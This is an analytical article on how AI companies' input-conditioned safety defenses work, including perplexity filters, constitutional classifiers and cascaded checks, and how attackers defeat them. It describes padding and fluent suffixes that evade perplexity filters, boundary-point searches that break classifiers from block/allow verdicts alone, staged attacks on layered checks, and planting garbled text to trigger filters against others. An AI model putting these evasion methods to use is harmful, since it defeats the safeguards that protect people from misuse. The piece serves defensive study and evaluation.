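# Can attackers exploit safety mechanisms that adapt to their input?

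## What it means for a defense to depend on its input

Companies that offer large language models to the public add safety mechanisms such as filters on what users send, classifiers that cut off dangerous answers, and routers that send sensitive questions to another model. Many of these are *input-conditioned defenses*, which compute something from the incoming text and use the result to decide whether to intervene and how strongly. A *static defense* makes the same intervention for every input. Examples are fixed permissions, fixed model weights, and a constant vector added to the model's internal state. Input-conditioned defenses are popular because they mostly leave harmless use alone, but they are vulnerable because attackers often write part of the text on which the decision depends.

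Attackers can exploit defenses that adapt to their input. They can get harmful requests past them, trigger them against other people's harmless work, and learn their limits from the decisions they make. Whether static defenses do better is harder to answer, because "static" covers very different things. A fixed warning in the prompt has failed under determined attack about as badly as filters have, while a tool that the system has switched off stays off regardless of what anyone writes. Good classifiers fall somewhere in between, because they make attacks take a lot of time and resources but don't rule them out.

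### The path of a prompt

In a typical deployment, one check screens a request before it reaches the model, and another screens the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier (a model trained to sort text into harmful and permissible) examines the prompt and a second examines the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the input check with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with its prompt, because attackers had got models to write answers in a code that looked innocent without the prompt.

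Running a large classifier over everything takes a lot of compute, so they also arranged the checks in a cascade. A classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, about a tenth in one version, to a stronger one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway when producing text.

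A defense can reroute a flagged request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's Fable 5 uses *fallback*, which sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. The input also includes more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks extend to stored memory, connected services, web search results and files, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

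### A signal and a rule

Write x for everything the model is about to read. An input-conditioned defense computes a signal s(x) from it and applies a rule c(s) that sets the intervention. In a plain filter, s(x) is a score for how harmful x looks, and the rule compares it with a threshold τ:

c(s) = block if s ≥ τ, and let through if s < τ.

For a linear probe, the signal is s(x) = σ(w·ψ(x) + b), where ψ(x) is the activations, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Besides blocking, the rule can escalate in a cascade or pick a model in a router. *Activation steering* changes a model's internal state during inference, usually by adding a vector v. The rule can set how much of v to add, so that the state h becomes h + c(s(x))·v. If c is a constant, the steering is static.

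Suppose the input consists of a harmless or legitimate part u and a part a that the attacker writes. The attacker cannot change s, c or τ, which run on someone else's server, but the choice of a partly determines s(u, a), and through it the intervention. In a static defense, c is constant, so no choice of a can affect the intervention. This is the only formal difference between the two kinds of defense. It guarantees that the attacker cannot switch a static intervention off, but not that the intervention is effective.

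The extent of the attacker's partial control depends on what s measures. If s tracks what the attacker needs, lowering it spoils the attack. Cunningham and colleagues measured something close to this effect. They took two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer, and applied the same changes to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, so evading the classifier meant losing a good part of the model's ability. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a cleverer disguise could reduce accuracy even less.

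### How much a defense depends on the input

In a literal sense, every refusal depends on the input. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents still answers questions about bread, so something in its fixed weights serves the function of s and c. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) still count an ordinary trained network as static, because nothing alters its parameters or its inputs when it runs. They contrast it with defenses that change one or the other at test time, for instance by "conditioning directly on the input". This distinction is sensible, but dependence on the input is a matter of degree.

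The defenses that depend least on their input set limits that hold whatever the input contains. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that "deterministically disables" certain tools and confines browsing to stored copies of pages. The setting is a response to *prompt injection*, instructions that someone other than the user has hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or file. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that a malicious page can still influence the model, but Lockdown Mode closes the routes by which stolen data would leave. It also removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful, and OpenAI still does not promise that no data can escape.

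Removing a capability in training also belongs at this end. The Chinese company Moonshot filtered hacking-related material out of the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. No prompt can undo the filtering, but it protects only to the extent that it removed the ability, and most of the ability remained.

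Other defenses apply one fixed intervention to all inputs and rely on the model to act on it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents, includes a defense that tells the agent at the start to follow only its original task and appends the same reminder after every file or terminal output, whether or not that output contains an attack. The reminder stays the same, but its effect depends on the input because the model has to weigh it against whatever the attacker wrote. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, calls its own layer of instructions the "most brittle" of four because instructions and data pass through the same context window. It contrasts this layer with isolation, credential and network controls, which an agent cannot manipulate through language.

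The most input-dependent defenses measure a signal and use it to choose the intervention. Examples include perplexity filters, input classifiers, conditional steering, safety routing and INFUSE's guard models, which judge each piece of content.

Some designs don't fit the scale well. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system that uses the user's query to decide which steps an agent may take and what data may flow where, and then applies that plan to all untrusted material. CaMeL depends on its input, but the input it depends on is the user's query, which a hostile web page cannot write. It therefore seems more useful to ask whose text determines the intervention than whether any text does.

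### What attackers want, and who can try

An attacker can attack an input-conditioned defense in three ways. *Suppression* means changing an input so that the defense classifies it as harmless and does not intervene. *Triggering* means planting content that makes the defense intervene against harmless use or useful analysis. *Probing* means sending inputs and watching the responses to learn what makes the defense intervene.

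Users have the most obvious reason to suppress a defense. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, usually has to suppress a classifier. A third party whose text the model reads may also want to suppress a detector, to get an injected instruction past it. Triggering a defense mostly serves third parties, since users gain little from blocking themselves. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) models this attack with a server, a user and an attacker who gets text into the user's requests, for example through a tampered prompt template. A malware author may also want to trigger a defense, so that an AI analyst refuses to look at the malware.

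Security researchers had names for the first two, suppression and triggering, long before chatbots. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) discusses attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors. In an *integrity* attack, the learned detector takes hostile input for normal, which is suppression. An *availability* attack was broader than triggering, since it caused so many errors, in both directions, that the system became useless. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses a narrower definition that is close to triggering. It describes denial of service that usually works by getting benign input blocked, for example when an unscrupulous merchant wants a competitor's sales traffic to look like an intrusion.

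Attackers can probe the defense for either purpose. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that even a reply like "Request denied" lets an attacker map what the system accepts. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, but one who doesn't know the type of boundary may need a number that grows with the size of the whole input space. A user sees the classifier's verdicts directly, while someone who plants a web page usually doesn't, but can first test the text from their own account if the same classifier protects everyone.

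A defense can counter probing by hiding its verdict, but this hurts honest users, who can't tell when it has acted on their requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the company apologized and made the safeguard visible after an outcry. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company also makes some probing cost money by billing for certain refusals "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It bills only in the categories where its classifiers are least often wrong about harmless requests.

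### Errors and access

A *false positive* is a harmless input that the defense flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful input that it misses. Lowering the threshold τ reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic does this deliberately. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifier blocks so that a minor jailbreak reaches only those requests and nothing dangerous. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding.

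A better signal can ease this trade-off by reducing both errors. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. But at any given quality of signal, a wide margin makes the defense harder to suppress, because the input has to look very clearly safe. It should also make the defense easier to trigger, because less suspicious text is needed.

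Published error rates are weak evidence about that second danger. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. This is a good measure of how often ordinary customers get interrupted, but it doesn't show how often they would be if somebody were trying to interrupt them.

The usual measure of an attacker's success is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. A low ASR can understate the risk, because attackers can easily make many attempts and reuse the ones that work. In the same paper, testers sent 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and found 13 serious vulnerabilities, roughly two per hundred thousand queries. Yet four of the 13 could get answers to all eight forbidden test questions, with at least half the detail that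 an unguarded model gives.

Success also depends on what the attacker can see. With *white-box access*, the attacker knows the system's internals, including its parameters, and can compute in which direction to change an input. With *black-box access*, the attacker sees only the system's responses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide black-box access by whether the responses include numerical scores or only the final text. They and Barreno and colleagues all assume that the attacker knows the defense's design, as is standard in security. Even white-box access is realistic for a guard model with public weights, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

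### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

Many evaluations of language-model defenses replay a fixed collection of known jailbreaks or injections and report how many succeed. Those prompts worked against some earlier model when they were published, but they were written by people who had never seen the defense being tested. The developers of the defense have very likely seen the prompts.

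An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the particular defense it faces. (Croce and colleagues apply the word "adaptive" to defenses, but keeping it for attacks is less confusing.) A suppressing attacker searches for a text a that makes the model comply while keeping s(u, a) below τ. A triggering attacker searches for a text that raises s above τ for as many harmless requests u as possible. Both attackers include the signal in their objective, unlike someone who reuses an old prompt from a public list.

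Security depends on the worst input an attacker can find, but a fixed test set only estimates a defense's average performance against past attacks. Croce and colleagues note that, for image classifiers, testing with an attack weaker than the best possible one gives only an upper bound on robustness. The true robustness can be much lower. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked twelve defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

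A defense that survives even a serious adaptive test may still fail against attacks that the test didn't find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program sent 569,000 queries to the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every test question. Expert testers outside the program did find one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

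## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter is one of the simplest input-conditioned defenses. It measures only how unusual a prompt's wording is, regardless of the request, on the assumption that attacks look stranger than ordinary text. That assumption held for the attacks of 2023, but researchers have since found several ways to evade the filter.

### Measuring how strange a text is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens, the perplexity is

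PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

The negative logarithm of a token's probability measures how surprising that token is, in units called nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the notation of the previous section, s(x) is PPL(x), and the filter blocks any input that scores τ or more.

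These filters were a response to the greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) (Zou et al., 2023). GCG adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. The search needs white-box access to some model, but the suffixes often work on other models too. The search doesn't reward readable text, and most 20-token sequences are gibberish, so the suffixes it finds almost always are too. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 of these prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small model with public weights. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those they counted as real attacks scored above 200.

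The simplest filter scores the whole prompt at once, so it is sensitive to length. Suppose an ordinary request of 100 tokens averages 3 nats per token, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix that averages 7.

| Text scored | Average nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3.00 | 20 |
| The request with the suffix | 3.67 | 39 |
| 1,000 ordinary tokens with the suffix | 3.08 | 22 |
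| Any 10 tokens inside the suffix | 7.00 | 1,097 |

The suffix nearly doubles the short prompt's score but barely changes the score when it follows 1,000 ordinary tokens. Real GCG prompts reach an overall perplexity of 1,000 because their suffixes often exceed 7 nats of surprisal per token and make up about half of the text.

A windowed filter deals with dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and acting on the highest score. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, cut the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, moved a 10-token window along one token at a time, so that a strange passage isn't missed because it is split between two chunks.

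Alon and Kamfonas were concerned about false positives. They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts, and some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. High scores were common for short inputs that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In a short text, a single odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which doubling the last letter of a four-word sentence raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was almost exactly 1,000, so a filter using it would have blocked the sentence because of this typo.

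To solve this, they trained a classifier on perplexity and token count. Suffix attacks have high perplexity and are fairly long, while many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity are very short, so the two measures together separate them much better than perplexity alone. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

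### The first adaptive tests

Jain and colleagues tested filters on five open models with about seven billion parameters each. They set the threshold at the highest score of any plain request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so that the filter would react only to what the suffix added. The windowed filter caught all ordinary GCG suffixes, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others.

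They then gave the attacker white-box knowledge of the filter and added perplexity to the quantity that the search minimizes:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl.

L_target is low when the model is likely to comply, L_ppl is low when the text is fluent, and α sets the balance between the two. At α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. At higher values of α, the suffixes no longer helped the attacker. Shorter suffixes did better. With 10 tokens, the attack worked on 52% of requests and 32% of the suffixes passed the windowed filter, so at most about a third could have both worked and passed that filter.

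Jain and colleagues concluded that filtering was more promising for text than it had been for images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but has to replace text one whole token at a time, and the search could not find text that both broke the model and passed the filter. GCG also already needed five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. This conclusion applied mainly to the windowed filter, since a modest adaptation had already beaten the whole-prompt version. They also left open whether someone would build a better search method.

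Even at this level of protection, the filters flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of normal instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of prompts and the windowed filter about 9%, with a high of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten harmless requests. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead, much as later cascades do.

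### Attacks that lower the score

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, gave models a deliberately trivial safety rule, never to write the word "purple". Nobody can dispute whether an answer breaks this rule, so any failure is a failure to enforce it. A perplexity filter added to three specially trained models stopped every GCG suffix. When the researchers put very predictable text in front of the same suffixes, the defense's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on the third.

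Almost all of the padded attacks scored lower than any of the natural questions. Kim and colleagues inferred that no classifier based on perplexity and length could have separated the two, which seems right for a score averaged over the whole prompt. But the suffixes were as garbled as before; the padding diluted their effect on the average, as in the third row of the table. Kim and colleagues didn't test a windowed filter, which would still have scored the garbled part separately.

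Results from Mura and colleagues suggest that a window would have helped a lot. They tested two attacks that use long templates, one of which puts about 500 tokens of template before a suffix of about 25. A whole-prompt filter did not reduce the success rate of either attack on any of 13 models. A sliding window reduced both rates to between 0% and about 3% when a suitable separate model computed the perplexity. The results were erratic when the model under attack computed it instead. One attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 94.3% of the time with or without that version of the filter, but 0% when the separate model did the scoring.

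So better measurement can fix dilution. A suffix that is fluent from beginning to end is much harder to filter, but Jain and colleagues had found such suffixes difficult to produce. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, got around this difficulty by building suffixes from tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. Their method needs white-box access to a small model in the same family as the target. It finds eight suffixes in about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about five hours for a single GCG search.

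Li and Liu reached an average success rate of 76.9% across 13 open models, counting an attack as successful if any of the eight suffixes worked. A whole-prompt filter with the usual threshold of 1,000 lowered this only to 76.0%, but it lowered the success rate of a comparable set of GCG suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%. The difficulty Jain and colleagues ran into was therefore mostly a weakness of GCG, and the search's heavy computing requirements have largely gone too. However, Li and Liu didn't test a filter that scores the suffix by itself, and their suffixes did no better on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 than a simple instruction to begin the answer with agreement.

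Perplexity filters are established enough that, according to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), attacks in effect have to keep perplexity low. The paper argues against computing perplexity with a large language model because scores from different models can't be compared and are hard to interpret. It instead proposes a score based on N-grams, which are short sequences of tokens.

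An attack can pass a perplexity filter without becoming weaker. Li and Liu's fluent suffixes worked better on average than the garbled ones, whereas the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues measured made the model much less capable. Garbled text is a by-product of one method of searching for jailbreaks, so attackers can avoid it with little loss of effectiveness by using another method.

### Attacks that were never strange

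Many attackers don't have to lower the perplexity of their prompts. The 23 handwritten jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed were meant to persuade GPT-4, and their perplexity was about the same as that of normal text. This differs from optimizing against the signal, because perplexity didn't distinguish these attacks from normal text, and the filter would have missed them even if nobody had known it existed.

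LatentBreak, which Mura and colleagues introduced in October 2025, produces such prompts automatically. It replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms and keeps the replacements that make the model's internal state look more like its state on harmless requests. The attack needs white-box access. Its search doesn't use perplexity, but the prompts stay short and readable. Mura and colleagues set their sliding-window filter to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts and tested it on 13 models. LatentBreak's success rate averaged about 42% across the models without the filter and 39% with it, while GCG's fell to zero on every model. With the filter, LatentBreak's rate ranged from 84% on Qwen-7B to 5% on a version of Llama 3 with extra training against jailbreaks. The filter's threshold is somewhat uncertain, because 0.5% of their 600 harmless prompts is only three prompts.

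A good windowed filter can also catch some readable text. The same paper tested PAIR and TAP, two black-box attacks in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another model agrees to it. On Vicuna-13B, the filter reduced PAIR's success from 66% to 19% and TAP's from 70% to 15%. The rewritten prompts were more than five times as long as the original requests, and Mura and colleagues found that wordy prompts of this kind tend to contain at least one odd stretch. Neither attack was designed to evade a perplexity filter, so these numbers probably overstate how well the defense works.

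The same difference between garbled and readable attacks appears in prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter on emails that Google's Gemini model retrieves for a user. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces ordinary sentences. It is attractive because it requires little extra computation, as the model already computes most of the necessary probabilities.

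In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models behind a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records are 100 prompts counted once for each combination of model and threshold, so the 346 successes represent at most 100 different jailbreaks. The filter flagged nothing at its lowest threshold, so it couldn't flag anything at the four higher ones, and those settings add no information. About three quarters of the successes came from a single model, IBM's Granite 4.1. The attackers didn't adapt their prompts to the filter, and the test included no harmless traffic. Still, zero detections on 100 widely available prompts is a serious failure for a defense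 against jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues found that the attacks scored at or below the range of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would block most ordinary users.

Their audit covered five other defenses that operate on the input, and most had trouble for similar reasons. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Both are designed for attacks that sit in a fragile or removable piece of text, but a role-play scenario has no such piece. Two more defenses rewrite or reconstruct the prompt, which preserves its meaning and therefore the attack. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without any defense, and the best of these four reduced it by only 2.7 percentage points. On Microsoft's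 Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the rate from 24% to 38%, perhaps because the scrambled text made the model less likely to recognize a request it should refuse.

The remaining defense monitors a conversation for signs of harm as it develops. Pratap and colleagues tested it with requests split across four turns, each of which looked innocent. It missed 88% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks and raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations where no jailbreak succeeded. The researchers had to supply part of the monitor's decision rule themselves, so a different version might do better.

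Shorter windows and a better scoring model can make it harder for attackers to lower an attack's perplexity score. Tuning the filter does little against attacks that never had a high score, so the defender needs a signal that depends on what the text means, such as a trained classifier.

### Planting strange text to trigger the filter

All of these attacks try to keep the perplexity score low. An attacker who wanted to trigger the filter would instead raise the score by planting garbled text in a harmless document. None of these studies measured this attack, so the only evidence that it would work is arithmetic and the false positives that occur without an attacker.

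The number of garbled tokens needed to trigger a perplexity filter depends heavily on whether the filter scores the whole prompt or a short window. Suppose a document has 1,000 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, and an attacker adds garbled text at 10 nats per token, about as strange as a typical GCG suffix. Raising the whole document to a perplexity of 1,000 would take roughly 1,260 garbled tokens. With a 10-token window and the same threshold, 10 are enough. Windowed scoring keeps ordinary text from diluting garbled text, whether the garbled text is an attacker's own suffix or was planted in a harmless document. Defenders who switch from whole-prompt to windowed filtering therefore probably make the filter harder to suppress but easier to trigger.

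If ordinary prompts often contain one strange stretch, a real windowed filter would need a threshold higher than 1,000, which would make it somewhat harder to trigger. Random typing might not be enough. Li and Liu's random-character suffixes had an average perplexity of 871, and their whole-prompt filter barely affected them. But an attacker who has the scoring model can search for text with higher perplexity, and the text doesn't need to do anything else.

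A windowed filter wrongly flags about 9% of normal instructions even when nobody is trying to trigger it, so an attacker who is trying should trigger it more often. Long documents should also be more likely to be flagged than the short prompts in these tests, because they contain many more windows and often include code, tables or strings of random characters for legitimate reasons.

The damage this would do depends on how the system handles flagged text. If an email assistant drops only the flagged message, a hostile sender mostly succeeds in hiding their own email. If it refuses the whole request, one planted message could stop it from summarizing an inbox. Garbled text in a shared file could likewise make the rest of the file unavailable, including parts other people wrote.

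## Input classifiers and what their verdicts reveal

A trained classifier scores a request by its meaning, so an attacker can't get past it just by writing fluently. AI companies now use such classifiers to guard their models' most dangerous knowledge, and people have needed many hours to break the best ones. But each time a classifier blocks or allows a request, the attacker learns something about where its limit is. In February 2026, researchers showed that an automated search can defeat two leading classifiers using only these decisions to block or allow.

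### From written rules to a score

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category in the rules. They expanded this set with translations, paraphrases, versions rewritten as known types of jailbreak, and new attacks invented by a model. They added a large pool of harmless requests to keep false positives down, then trained language models on these labeled examples to predict whether a text is harmful. Since the training data is generated from the rules, the developers can respond to a new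 threat by editing the rules and retraining.

The input classifier scores the whole prompt at once. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p_k is the estimate after token k, the score after t tokens is in effect the highest estimate so far,

s_t = max(p₁, …, p_t),

and the system cuts off the answer when s_t passes the threshold τ. As with a windowed perplexity filter, one suspicious stretch is enough, however harmless the rest is. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the risk that a single odd token stops a harmless answer. They averaged their probe's scores over neighboring tokens, 16 at a time during training.

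To set τ, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while flagging at most 5% of single-question chats from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They set similar limits for two other sets of requests. The threshold therefore depends on how many honest users the developer is willing to interrupt.

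### Thousands of hours of red-teaming

The best-known evidence for these classifiers comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours, plus or minus roughly 2,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

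This is impressive, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The partial successes are also hard to interpret, because the attackers behind the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. They either reworded a question until it looked innocent or produced very long answers that earned points through length.

The paper's summary also gives a rise in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points, but that figure comes from a later version, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automatically generated attacks instead of human attackers. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the later version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. So the paper didn't show that a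 single system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and refuse ordinary users only slightly more often.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question had more than 300,000 chats with it over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of forbidden questions. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

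The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real deployment, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and used what it found to retrain the classifiers.

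Later classifiers did better. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' final system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Breaking safeguards on biological misuse, one of the best-guarded subjects, took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, although AISI eventually broke every system it tested.

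All these results measure how long people take to find a jailbreak, so they are a poor guide to how well a classifier withstands a program that can send hundreds of thousands of queries.

### One bit per query

A deployed classifier normally hides its score. An attacker who probes it sees only whether it flagged the input, which is at most one bit of information and usually much less. If a share p of the attacker's attempts gets through, each verdict carries on average

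H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. When half the attempts get through, this is a full bit. When one in a thousand gets through, it is about 0.011 bits, so the attacker would need roughly ninety verdicts to learn as much.

Small improvements to an attack are very hard to detect from the verdict alone. Suppose a classifier blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more, and a harmful prompt scores 0.99. If an attacker rewords the prompt and the score drops to 0.97, the attacker could build on that change, but the verdict is still "blocked", just as it would be after a useless change. Attacks like GCG avoid this problem by reading scores or other internals, which a company can withhold. Hiding the score therefore looked like quite strong protection.

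*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an attack, BPJ, that needs only black-box access to a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input. BPJ searches for a passage of text that makes the classifier let through any harmful request that follows. Nearly every candidate passage fails on the real request, so BPJ compares candidates on easier versions of it. It looks for "boundary points", which are versions that get through with some of the current candidates but not with others. Verdicts on these versions are mixed, so even a slight improvement in the candidates shows up in them. The versions get harder as the candidates get better, until the search reaches the original request.

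AISI tested BPJ on biological misuse against the Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025 and the input classifier that guarded OpenAI's GPT-5. Graders scored each answer by the specific technical details it contained. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. It raised the average score on questions not used in the search from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic re-prompting. The search against OpenAI's classifier took 800,000 queries, cost about $210, and raised the average to 75.6%. The averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate what a single attempt yields, but an attacker can try again.

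The participants in Anthropic's public demonstration needed 3,700 hours and roughly half as many queries as BPJ to find one universal jailbreak. The $330 is only a small part of what BPJ cost. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it relied on a simple human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals. Still, an attacker only has to develop the method once. A search on a few questions produced passages that worked on many others, and blocking one passage doesn't stop the search from finding another.

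Anthropic and OpenAI both built specific countermeasures before AISI published, but by May an evaluation from Anthropic suggested that the classifiers alone were still vulnerable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BPJ to get 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The attack lowered the models' performance on science benchmarks by less than 5%. With only 25 prompts, each one changes the evasion rate by four percentage points. The rate also counts every exchange that the classifier failed to block, whether or not the answer was useful to an attacker.

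The small loss of ability under BPJ matters more than its exact evasion rate. Cunningham and colleagues had measured two disguises that made a model much worse at hard science questions, which gave some hope that evading a classifier would always spoil the answer. Other attacks in the new evaluation still fit that pattern. Complicated ciphers got between 52% and 92% of prompts past the classifier but reduced the model's ability by about a third. BPJ leaves the question in plain language, so the model can ignore the added passage and answer. Passages that lowered the classifier's score further did not further reduce the model's ability.

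Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a jailbroken model being less capable. Long tasks may be a partial exception, since some of the jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on average in a preliminary test with an AI agent.

### Knowing which layer refused

A system with several checks can reveal more than one bit if the attacker can tell which check blocked a request. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which one classifier screens the prompt, an open model with 14 billion parameters answers, and a second classifier screens the answer. Its thresholds were strict enough that it refused 15% of harmless requests, which favors the defender. The strongest ordinary attack tested, which rephrases requests with persuasion techniques, had an ASR of 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use.

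They then attacked the pipeline in stages, using black-box access that also showed where each request had failed. They first found text that got requests past the input classifier, then kept it and searched for additional text that would get past the output classifier. Combining this with the rephrasing attack on the model gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 71%, the best of four combinations. A question counted as a success if any of 40 rephrasings worked.

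Adding layers of checks multiplies an attacker's work only if the attacker can't tell which layer refused a request. As a hypothetical example, if one candidate text in 1,000 gets past the first check and, independently, one in 1,000 gets past the second, an attacker who learns only that the pipeline refused has to get past both at once, which takes about 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 attempts. An attacker who can see which check refused can get past them one at a time, in about 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 attempts.

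Hiding the source of a refusal doesn't stop every staged attack. McKenzie and colleagues also developed one against a substitute pipeline, built from a different open model, and transferred it to the real target with an ASR of 33%. They tested which candidates worked on the target's individual classifiers, so an outsider without that access wouldn't achieve quite the same rate. The transferred attack would fail against an output classifier that scores an answer as it appears, because the classifier would process the harmful content before the text meant to fool it.

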